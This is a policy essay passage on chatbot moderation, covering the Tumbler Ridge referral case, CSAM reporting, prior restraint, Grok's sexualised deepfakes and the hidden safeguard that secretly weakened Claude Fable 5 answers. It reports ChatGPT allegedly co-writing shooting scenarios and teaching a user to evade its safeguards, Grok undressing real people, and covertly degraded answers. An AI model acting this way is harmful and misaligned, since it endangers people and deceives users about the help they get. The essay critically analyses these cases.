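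Review after the fact can also link accounts to each other. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two foreign influence operations, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes. The Russian operation hid behind a sham Latin American think tank, and the Iranian one got nearly 100 articles published under false names. A request for an opinion article about Latin American politics is harmless in itself, and a filter that blocked it would also block journalists and students. Whether it breaks the rules depends on who is asking and what they do with the text, which a provider can see only by comparing many requests.

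Stored conversations also help with misuse that nobody foresaw. A classifier is built to detect the harms its designers described, but a provider that learns of a new one can search past conversations for it. When Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's filters in June 2026, for example, stored traffic would have let Anthropic check whether anyone else had already used it.

### Reports about child abuse

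Child abuse material accounts for most of the reports to authorities that providers publish. In the United States the reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a clearing house called the CyberTipline. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 15,079 reports for January to June 2026 and divides most of them by how the company found the material:

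| How Anthropic found it | Reports |
|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child | 193 |

These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not account for the other 254. About 84% of the reports came from matching files with known images, which is a much safer basis for an accusation than a classifier's estimate. Very few concerned harm that someone would have to recognise from the conversation itself. Reports are rare compared with the 11.4 million bans Anthropic made in the same period.

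OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in those six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. OpenAI has far more users, and a company that searches harder will also report more, so the difference doesn't show that its products attract more abuse per user.

The law largely determines what a provider must report about child abuse images. For threats of violence, OpenAI has used its own threshold, and in 2025 it did not pass on a warning because the warning fell below that threshold.

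### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, wounded more than two dozen other people, and killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on that debate. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages and passed them to staff who could judge the context. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and OpenAI's management decided against it.

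A company spokesperson told reporters that the activity did not reach the threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard quotes the test with "or" instead of "and", which would make it much easier to meet. If both conditions had to hold, a believable plan with no date would not qualify, so the test would suit an immediate bomb threat but not a fixation that grows over most of a year. Van Rootselaar attacked almost eight months after the review, so even a reviewer who had read her intentions correctly might have found nothing imminent.

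Who made the decision, and why, is in dispute. Families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI in the United States. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs allege the company's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims about its global affairs team. In December, its position was that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The same article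 describes a complaint in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the reviewers applied the threshold faithfully and still reached the wrong decision, OpenAI needed a better threshold. If they asked for a referral and executives refused because of how it would look, a better threshold wouldn't have helped, and the company needed to protect the decision from people with other concerns.

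The ban also failed. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her as the suspect. A ban stops a user only if the provider recognises them when they return. If it doesn't, the provider also loses track of what they write next. OpenAI lost track of Van Rootselaar in this way, although she had already worried its staff.

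ChatGPT had already answered the Tumbler Ridge shooter before any reviewer looked at her conversations. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) describes an amended complaint alleging that the chatbot wrote elaborate mass shooting scenarios with her and helped with 3D printing a high-capacity magazine. A journalist who obtained some of the conversations reported that ChatGPT had also taught her how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government responded that this raised "serious questions", according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026). If these accounts are right, the trained refusals and filters also failed, and the review in June 2025 was a last chance to limit the damage.

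British Columbia argues that a warning to the police could have prevented the shooting. It might have, but the police would have received the report months before the attack, and nobody can know what they would have done with it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. Later in February its representatives met ministers in Ottawa, who called the meeting "disappointing". The company then told the government in writing that it would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered today, according to the news report *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

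OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process still uses the phrase "imminent and credible risk", but the company now applies the test more loosely. Its criteria allow that a user may be dangerous without having told ChatGPT the target, means or timing of an attack. This addresses the gap that the case exposed, but it also gives reviewers more discretion, which they will sometimes use to report people who would never have hurt anyone.

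OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to its October 30 post, which Bot Mutiny describes in detail. The post doesn't break the referrals down by country or outcome, or give a figure for an earlier quarter, so it doesn't show whether the new criteria led to more referrals or whether those referrals prevented any violence. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and updates every six months.

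In the same post, OpenAI announced steps short of a ban. ChatGPT will automatically end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting somebody, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Historians of school shootings will therefore lose access to those details too.

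In November OpenAI also introduced warnings for users who try to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning sets out the consequences and points to sources of help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Specialist support stays available during the pause. Repeat offenders may face longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. On December 9, OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary pauses over violence, which it developed with Moonshot, a violence prevention organisation.

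The Tumbler Ridge case shows one advantage of pausing an account instead of banning it. A user who expects to get the account back has less reason to open a new one, so OpenAI has a better chance of noticing if the person gets worse. But requiring several ended chats may protect innocent users less than it seems to. If the system wrongly flags a crime novelist's first chapter, it will probably flag the second for the same reason.

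Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence. Some teenagers who are wrongly banned will therefore also have to explain the ban to their parents. OpenAI is working on similar notices for pauses.

### What the review costs

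The logs that providers use to find dangerous users also contain everyone else's private conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and many probably don't expect a stranger to read what they wrote. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access, makes them work in secure systems and requires them to keep conversations confidential. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but reviewers still read users' private conversations.

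Governments can also ask for users' conversations, though a provider can only hand over those it has kept. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information about users, and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, although one request may cover more than one person.

Innocent people can also be reported. OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images, released in November 2026, gives some idea of how often automated flags are wrong. In OpenAI's own evaluation on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. At least close to half of the old classifier's flags must therefore have been on images that did not show abuse. At fal, one of the companies that tried the new classifier, reviewers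 confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Some of the remaining 28% may have been illegal in other ways, but they could also include a parent's photograph of a child's rash. Human review matters most here because such an accusation can do lasting damage even if the police drop the case.

Threats of violence are even harder to review, because reviewers have to predict what somebody will do. Suppose 10,000 users a year describe shootings in enough detail to worry a reviewer, and five of them mean it. Reporting all 10,000 would catch the five but also report 9,995 others to the police, many of them writers, gamers or angry teenagers. Reporting only those who name a place and a date would spare nearly all the innocent users, but it could miss all five. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter must reflect some choice between these extremes, and without data on the outcomes, nobody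 outside the company can judge whether that choice is a good one.

The remaining drawback is delay. Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT about gun violence over several days before OpenAI banned her, and she had received each answer before anyone reviewed it. When the danger builds up over months, as it did in her case, a review that takes a week can still come in time. But if a single answer contains everything the user needs, the user will still have it after a ban, even one imposed within an hour.

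## When should an answer be checked before it is shown, and when afterwards?

A filter avoids that delay, but it has to assess an answer before anyone has used it. Officials who censored books and newspapers before publication faced the same problem, and courts have long debated when such censorship is allowed.

### Why courts distrust prior restraint

A prior restraint is a restriction on speech that takes effect before publication, or before a court has finally ruled on whether the speech is lawful. Vargas Penagos, in *The digital prior restraint*, gives the licensing of books after the invention of printing as an early example. Authorities later licensed newspapers, films and pamphlets too. A court can also impose one through an injunction, an order that forbids a publication. The alternative is to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they broke the law.

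Licensing makes speakers ask for permission, and an injunction makes them go back to court to have it lifted. Both take time, and some people will decide that speaking isn't worth the trouble. The censor also has to guess a text's effects, because it hasn't had any yet. Refusing is safer for the censor, who may be blamed for approving a harmful text, while hardly anyone learns of the harmless texts the censor refuses.

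In 1971 the US government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret report on the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers in less than a week, and three of its judges complained about having to settle such hard questions so fast. The European Court of Human Rights is less strict about prior restraints than the American courts. It decided in 1991 that states may use them but that judges must examine them with "the most careful scrutiny", partly because news loses its value quickly. In 2012 it ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites over one allegedly unlawful page.

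Three years later the same court let Estonia hold a news site liable for hateful comments that the site's word filter had missed and that had stayed up for six weeks. Two dissenting judges warned that such liability would push websites to monitor everything and delete in advance. European judges distrust filtering before publication, but they have also allowed a state to penalise a company for filtering too little.

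Social media companies use upload filters, software that checks a post before it appears. Vargas Penagos argues that these are prior restraints because they act before publication and before any court has ruled. A user who disagrees has to appeal while the post stays blocked. Scale makes the errors worse. In the last quarter of 2024, Meta acted on 66.6 million pieces of Facebook content under its rules on nudity and sexual activity. Users appealed against 3.1 million of those decisions, and Meta restored about 1.3 million items after an appeal.

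That means about 42% of the appeals succeeded. The overall error rate was probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal wrong decisions. But users appealed fewer than 5% of the decisions, so many mistakes may have gone uncorrected. The figures also include content that Meta removed after it appeared, so they show how often moderation as a whole makes mistakes at this scale, not how often upload filters do.

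Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, argues that better software won't solve this problem because even a filter that applied its rules perfectly would act before any hearing and leave the user to challenge the result. This argument is strongest where people disagree about the rules. A hearing would add very little when a filter stops a known image of child abuse.

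### Does the objection apply to a company's own chatbot?

A chatbot's filter withholds the company's own text, not the user's. If it blocks a stabbing scene a novelist asked for, the novelist can still write their own and publish it. The free speech guarantee in the US Constitution also limits the government, not private companies.

European law gives users slightly stronger grounds for a challenge. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, but Vargas Penagos points out that a state must also protect free expression against interference by private parties. A platform can argue that moderation is its own free expression, but Vargas Penagos answers that this freedom carries duties. The platform's argument seems stronger when a chatbot provider makes it, because the provider is declining to produce text rather than removing someone else's.

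Although the legal doctrine mostly doesn't apply, some of the reasons behind it do. Delay matters less, because a filter decides in moments and the user can rephrase at once. But the user still has the burden of challenging the decision. The guesswork can be even worse than a censor's, since some streaming filters act on text the model hasn't written yet. Like officials, providers also have an incentive to refuse, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed. A filter that a company adds under that kind of pressure is harder to call a purely private choice.

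The case against prior restraint is a good reason to block less, but not necessarily a reason to investigate users more. Courts prefer punishment after publication partly because it comes with a trial, in which the accused hears the charge, brings evidence and gets a reasoned decision. A provider's later review need not include any of this. Its staff may read a private conversation and close the account, or even call the police, before the user knows about the review. Many users would rather lose an answer than risk that.

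### Four factors and four kinds of request

Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, compare prevention with punishment without assuming how strong the right to free speech is. They first imagine a button that makes one person lose interest in assaulting another, without hurting either. It seems obvious that you should press it. They then imagine a button that prevents all assaults. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, so this button would also prevent comforting hugs and pats on the back. A filter that blocks a whole category of speech resembles the second button.

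They weigh four factors:

- **Fit** is how closely a rule covers everything it should and nothing else. Prevention needs a precise rule. If the best available rule is a vague standard, such as a ban on "promoting hatred", it is better to judge each case afterwards. Precise rules are expensive to write, but a platform that applies them millions of times can spread the cost.
- **Error cost** compares missed harms with wrongful blocks. Costly misses favour prevention, and costly wrongful blocks favour punishment.
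- **Transparency** matters because companies usually prevent speech under internal policies that outsiders can't see, while a public case can remind people why a norm exists. Chiao and Harel quote John Stuart Mill's warning that governments can abuse prevention more easily than punishment, since almost any freedom makes some offence easier.
- **Norm adaptation** is the chance for a norm to change. Rosa Parks broke a rule by refusing to give up her seat, and the dispute helped to end the rule. Perfect prevention would have stopped her.

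Chiao and Harel give the factors no fixed weights. They conclude that prevention suits acts that a rule can specify tightly, that would do great harm, and that stable, widely shared norms condemn. They wrote about social media, but the factors also work for requests to a chatbot:

| | Bioweapons help | Defamation | Political criticism | Violent fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Clear core, blurred edge with research | Poor, depends on what is true | Poor, no agreed line | Poor, depends on intent |
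| Cost of a missed harm | Possibly thousands of deaths | A damaged reputation | Usually none | Usually none, rarely deaths |
| Cost of a wrongful block | Lost study or research | Lost reporting on the powerful | Lost dissent | Lost or weaker fiction |
| Value of public argument | Low | High for public figures | High | Moderate |
| Value of letting the norm change | Very low | Moderate | High | High |
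| Better choice | Before display | Mostly afterwards | Neither, except for threats | Mostly afterwards |

For bioweapons, the weak point is how closely the filter fits the danger. The factors support filtering instructions for making a virus spread more easily, but not a filter that also blocks a school question about giraffes, as Fable 5's filters did at launch. Anthropic's later rewrite of its biology rules was the kind of investment Chiao and Harel recommend for high-volume decisions. Secrecy is a harder problem. Chiao and Harel accept that a platform may work out its detailed rules on child abuse images in private, because debating them in public achieves little. A provider could say the same about pathogens, and publishing the exact boundary might help an attacker. But if the rules are secret, outsiders can't easily check whether they also block ordinary biology questions.

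Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. American law makes it hard for public figures to sue, and Chiao and Harel suggest one reason is that frightening people out of public debate might be worse than leaving some false claims unpunished. Anyone who thinks the unpunished claims are worse should want platforms to block possibly defamatory posts in advance. A chatbot's filter also can't tell from the words "the mayor took bribes" whether the mayor did, and if it blocked every such sentence, the chatbot couldn't summarise a corruption trial. Only one user sees the answer at first, so a correction may still arrive before the claim spreads.

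Reviewing answers after they are shown can still lead to a filter. If a person complains and the provider confirms that its model invented a crime, the provider can block that claim from then on. Chiao and Harel compare this to precedent in the courts, where a judgment on one dispute settles similar ones in advance. A committee of the European Parliament once proposed a comparable rule that would have banned upload filters except for detecting bots or content that a court or qualified staff had already classified as manifestly illegal.

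Chiao and Harel propose testing a filter for political speech by imagining that people with very different views from yours take it over. Somebody who is happy for a company to block "misinformation" may object once an opponent defines the word. They also separate claims that evidence can settle from claims that it can't. In their view, blocking a post that calls climate change fake loses little, because scientists have established the answer and a public hearing would probably change few minds, but a post that calls the urgency of climate change overrated deserves a reply.

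Reviewing political criticism after it is shown is no better than checking it beforehand. If a provider kept a file on users who asked for flyers against the Thai king, the file could harm a dissident far more than a refusal would. Unless the text threatens somebody, the provider should neither block it nor review it later.

The harm from violent fiction depends almost entirely on who is asking for it. Chiao and Harel note that people may only learn whether some words provoke violence by seeing what happens. A provider can't wait for a shooting, but it can wait to see more of the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers worried about the Tumbler Ridge shooter because of what she wrote over several days, and a filter that judged one scene at a time could hardly have distinguished her from a novelist. A provider can't wait in the same way with detailed instructions for an attack, because a killer could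 use them even if they appeared in a story.

Chiao and Harel worry most about platforms that operate worldwide, because a reader could once find a banned text in another country, and a global filter removes that option. They argue that companies can compete by offering different rules only where there is a strong norm against censorship, since payment companies and internet providers have to be willing to serve the permissive platforms. They add that if society is sure some speech should not exist, it makes no sense to block it on one site and allow it on another. The chatbot Grok soon became an example of this.

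### What happened with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X, formerly Twitter. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes pictures of children in sexual positions, some also showing physical harm, and cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, drawing on the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The New York Times and the same group estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

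That is more than two images a second. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each, about 70 people would have had to work day and night to look at them all. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X at first relied on the threat of punishment after the fact. In early January, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But Grok posted its pictures on a public network, where strangers could copy them before anyone reviewed the request, and banning the person who asked doesn't retrieve the copies. The person in the picture also had no part in the exchange. Chiao and Harel had already argued, in relation to child abuse images, that punishing those responsible does not undo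 the wrong.

The other weakness was that Grok could still make the pictures. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that removal and user sanctions deal with one case at a time, so the work grows with the number of harmful images while the cause remains. The article also criticises X for blocking certain prompts only in some countries, and calls for the block to apply worldwide. Users can get round a national block by hiding their location with a VPN, and someone in a country without the block can still make a picture of a person in Britain.

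The Grok case fits Chiao and Harel's conclusion very well. A rule against undressing real people in photographs is fairly precise, the harm is severe, and the norm is settled. A filter can't verify consent, so it would sometimes stop an adult from editing a picture of themselves in this way, but that is a small loss.

Just Security goes further and suggests that regulators might treat other capabilities as product defects, including writing malware and giving instructions for dangerous substances. The comparison is weaker there because security professionals need some of the same code as criminals, while hardly anybody has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. Grok also made images in public, whereas most text answers go to one person. The Grok case therefore supports filtering in advance where the harm is complete as soon as the content exists, but this is only a small part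 of what chatbots write.

### What the regulators demanded

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement of measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. But Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures, even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

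According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), British law required X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the worst kinds, and remove such content swiftly once it knew about it. Fast removal alone would therefore not be enough. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

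On February 3, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. The law covers services where users share content with each other. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the law gives Ofcom less power over standalone chatbots, even ones that can make the same pictures. Ofcom then announced tests of X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March.

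On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the related reporting and complaints duties. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, but X fixed this, and Ofcom made no finding on the age-check duties. It is still gathering evidence. If it believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides. Ofcom had not announced such a notice by its October update, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

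The European Union's investigation concerns an even earlier stage. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (January 26, 2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. X also had to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

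The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one report had rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. X had decided which services to assess, so it could leave out the one that caused the trouble. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't omit built-in services from their risk reports.

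On December 2 the EU also began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child abuse material. Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the rules they already have. More than ten months after the two investigations began, neither had produced a decision, so fines are a slow remedy.

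### A rule for choosing

A simple calculation can combine some of these considerations. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is harmful, $H$ the harm it would do, $u$ the share of that harm that later review cannot undo, and $B$ the cost of a wrongful block. If the provider shows the answer and reviews it later, the expected loss is $p \cdot u \cdot H$. If it blocks the answer, the expected loss is $(1-p) \cdot B$, because the block only costs something when the answer was harmless. Blocking in advance is better when

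$$p \cdot u \cdot H > (1-p) \cdot B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{B + uH}.$$

If $B = 1$, the threshold for a grave and mostly permanent harm ($H = 1000$, $u = 0.9$) is 1 in 901, or about 0.1%. For a mild harm that a correction can mostly repair ($H = 10$, $u = 0.2$), it is 33%. A wrongful block might do ten times as much harm if the text were political criticism, and the threshold in the mild case would then rise to 83%.

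The ratio $uH/B$ is the largest number of wrongful blocks worth accepting to stop one harmful answer. It is 900 for the grave harm and 2 for the mild one. The made-up filter described earlier blocked about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it would be well worth using against the grave harm but not against the mild one. A provider that uses one threshold for every category will therefore almost certainly set it wrong for some of them.

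Faster review lowers $u$, which matters much more for mild harms than for grave ones. If $u$ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the threshold for the mild harm rises from 10% to 33%, so the provider can show many answers that it would otherwise block. The threshold for the grave harm rises only from about 0.1% to 0.5%, so good reviewers can replace a filter on insults but not one on pathogens.

The rule assumes that a block prevents the harm, but an attacker may rephrase the request or use another model. If only one in ten correct blocks prevented the harm, the threshold for the grave harm would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%.

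It also leaves out the harm of delaying answers that turn out to be fine. Suppose that waiting for the filter does a hundredth as much harm to a user as a wrongful block. Over a million requests, the delays would do as much harm as 10,000 wrongful blocks, twice the 5,000 in the earlier example. Some streaming designs avoid most of this delay. Later review also harms users, through lost privacy and mistaken bans.

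Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and a classifier's score may be a poor estimate of it. Suppose a provider thinks that $p$ is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, which is above the threshold for the grave harm, so the provider should block the request even though $p$ may well be below the threshold. This is a reasonable defence of the safety margin on Fable 5, but it is easy to abuse, for the reason Mill gave. If $H$ is large enough, a provider can justify blocking almost anything by imagining a small chance of disaster. The estimate of $p$ therefore needs some evidence, such as tests or past misuse.

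Finally, the rule adds up harm without regard to who bears it. It treats 5,000 users losing one answer each in a year as no better or worse than 50 biologists losing 100 each, even though most of the 5,000 will forget about it and the biologists may have to give up the product.

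## What should a refused user be told?

Biologists can plan around a filter that keeps blocking answers to their questions, but only if they know a filter is responsible. What the provider tells them affects whether they rephrase the request, switch to another model, complain, or keep trusting an answer they shouldn't.

### From silence to a full explanation

Suppose a pharmacist uploads a 40-page safety report and asks a chatbot to summarise it. One page describes how a toxin damages nerves, and a biology filter wrongly triggers on it. The provider could then tell the pharmacist anything from nothing at all to the full story:

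| What the pharmacist gets | What the pharmacist can do |
|---|---|
| A deliberately weakened summary, with no notice | Nothing, unless the summary is bad enough to notice |
| A generic error | Try again or give up, since it could be an outage |
| Notice that a safety filter acted | Stop resending, use another tool, complain |
| The category, here biology | Guess that the toxin page is to blame and remove it |
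| The rule and the passage that triggered the filter | Remove the page at once, or argue that the rule allows it |
| All of this and a way to contest the block | Ask someone to reverse it |

A weakened summary is the worst of these, because the pharmacist may act on it. A generic error mostly wastes time, because people assume there was an outage and resend the request, and the filter usually stops it again. Naming the category helps most when the request is short. Someone who types one sentence about snake venom and learns that a biology filter stopped it can work out what triggered the filter. Someone who submits a 40-page report still has to search for the passage responsible, and the search takes much longer when an AI agent has read hundreds of files.

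An explanation is of little use if nobody can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes an `identifier blocked` error, which means that OpenAI has cut off one of a developer's users because it is highly confident that the person broke its rules. The error made clear what had happened, but as of mid-2026 OpenAI could not unblock an individual user. European law requires some online services to give users both the reasons for a decision and a way to contest it.

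### The hidden safeguards on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, users saw a notice if their questions about hacking or biology triggered a filter. But a paragraph in the 319-page system card said that safeguards for requests about building the most advanced AI models would "not be visible to the user". No other model would take over, and Fable would answer the request itself, but less well than it could. Anthropic has since replaced that paragraph, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), a post by the programmer Simon Willison, preserves the original.

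Anthropic named three ways to do this. It could change the user's prompt before the model read it. It could switch on a small set of extra trained weights for the flagged request, a technique called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Or it could use a steering vector, which shifts the numbers the model computes as it works. If those numbers at some stage are $h$ and the chosen direction is $v$, the model continues from

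$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and a larger $\alpha$ pushes the answer further in that direction. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to Anthropic, which also monitored the model for signs of distress and found no increase in the version it launched.

The targets included software for training large models, systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company also worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It later gave a national security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

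Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations had sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened responses. The actual percentage was probably lower, because companies that build AI tend to use it heavily and so probably sent more than 0.1% of the traffic.

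Critics began protesting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them, and their objections differed. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while everyone else fell behind. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

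Anthropic could have met Lambert and Ball's objections by telling users about each refusal, but it could have satisfied Howard only by lifting the restriction. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. That seems right, because a company may refuse to help a customer but should not secretly give them worse help.

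On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down on keeping the safeguard secret. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told reporters, and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers would receive a reason for the refusal. The company added the change to the system card on June 11. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the old safeguard as a silent switch to a weaker model, but according to the original system card, it did not switch models.

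*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation to developers that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. A visible filter would therefore need a wider margin, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

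Even with more wrongful blocks, the visible filter looks like the better choice. Suppose it stopped three times as many requests as the hidden one had weakened, or about 9 in 10,000. Each of those users would get an answer from Opus 4.8 and know why it was weaker, while a researcher who unknowingly received bad code from Fable could lose weeks. The extra blocks also seem to have been temporary. By September 2026 Anthropic listed AI development among the filter categories with the lowest false positive rates, though it gave no figures. Other visible filters became narrower too. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

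The hidden safeguard would probably have been least effective against the people it targeted. A company that trains large models measures how fast its code runs and compares several AI systems, so it would soon notice a bad answer that a student might miss. Because Anthropic had announced the practice without telling anyone when it applied, every machine learning researcher who got a poor answer had to wonder whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard was responsible.

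OpenAI also began downgrading requests before its notices were complete. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the weaker GPT-5.2 while the company was still working on notifications within its products. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes what appears to be an OpenAI message promising to add notices to all versions of Codex. By the end of April 2026, users could see the switch in a product notice and in the model name in the API logs, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). A careful developer can therefore detect a switch from these records, which would not reveal a weakened answer from the same model.

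### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Under it, Claude should be open about declining a request, and passing off a watered-down answer as a full one is a form of dishonesty. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons. But whatever a deployer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

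OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows a model to decline to discuss a topic. It doesn't allow the model to mislead the user by saying something false or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

Both companies therefore ask their models for roughly a plain notice, not the full reason. These rules cover what the model writes, but not what a filter outside the model does. Fable's hidden safeguards would have produced the kind of answer that the constitution calls dishonest, though the company made that choice rather than the model. It would be odd to hold Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than the system that controls what Claude can say.

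### What the notices contain now

When one of Anthropic's filters blocks a request through the API, the response carries the label `refusal`. It usually also has a category and a short explanation. There are five categories:

- `cyber`, for possible help with hacking
- `bio`, for possible biological harm
- `frontier_llm`, for the development of competing AI models
- `reasoning_extraction`, for attempts to copy out the model's hidden reasoning
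- `general_harms`, for everything else in the usage policy

In Anthropic's example, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm", which adds almost nothing to the category `cyber`. If a refusal fits no named category, both fields are empty. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* adds that a refusal by the model itself can carry the same `refusal` label, so a developer has to check the category, which may be missing, to see whether a filter acted.

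The response has no field for the rule or for the text that triggered the filter. It also doesn't show whether that text was in the user's message, a file, a search result or a stored memory. The pharmacist's software would receive `bio` and a sentence about biological harm, but nothing about the toxin page.

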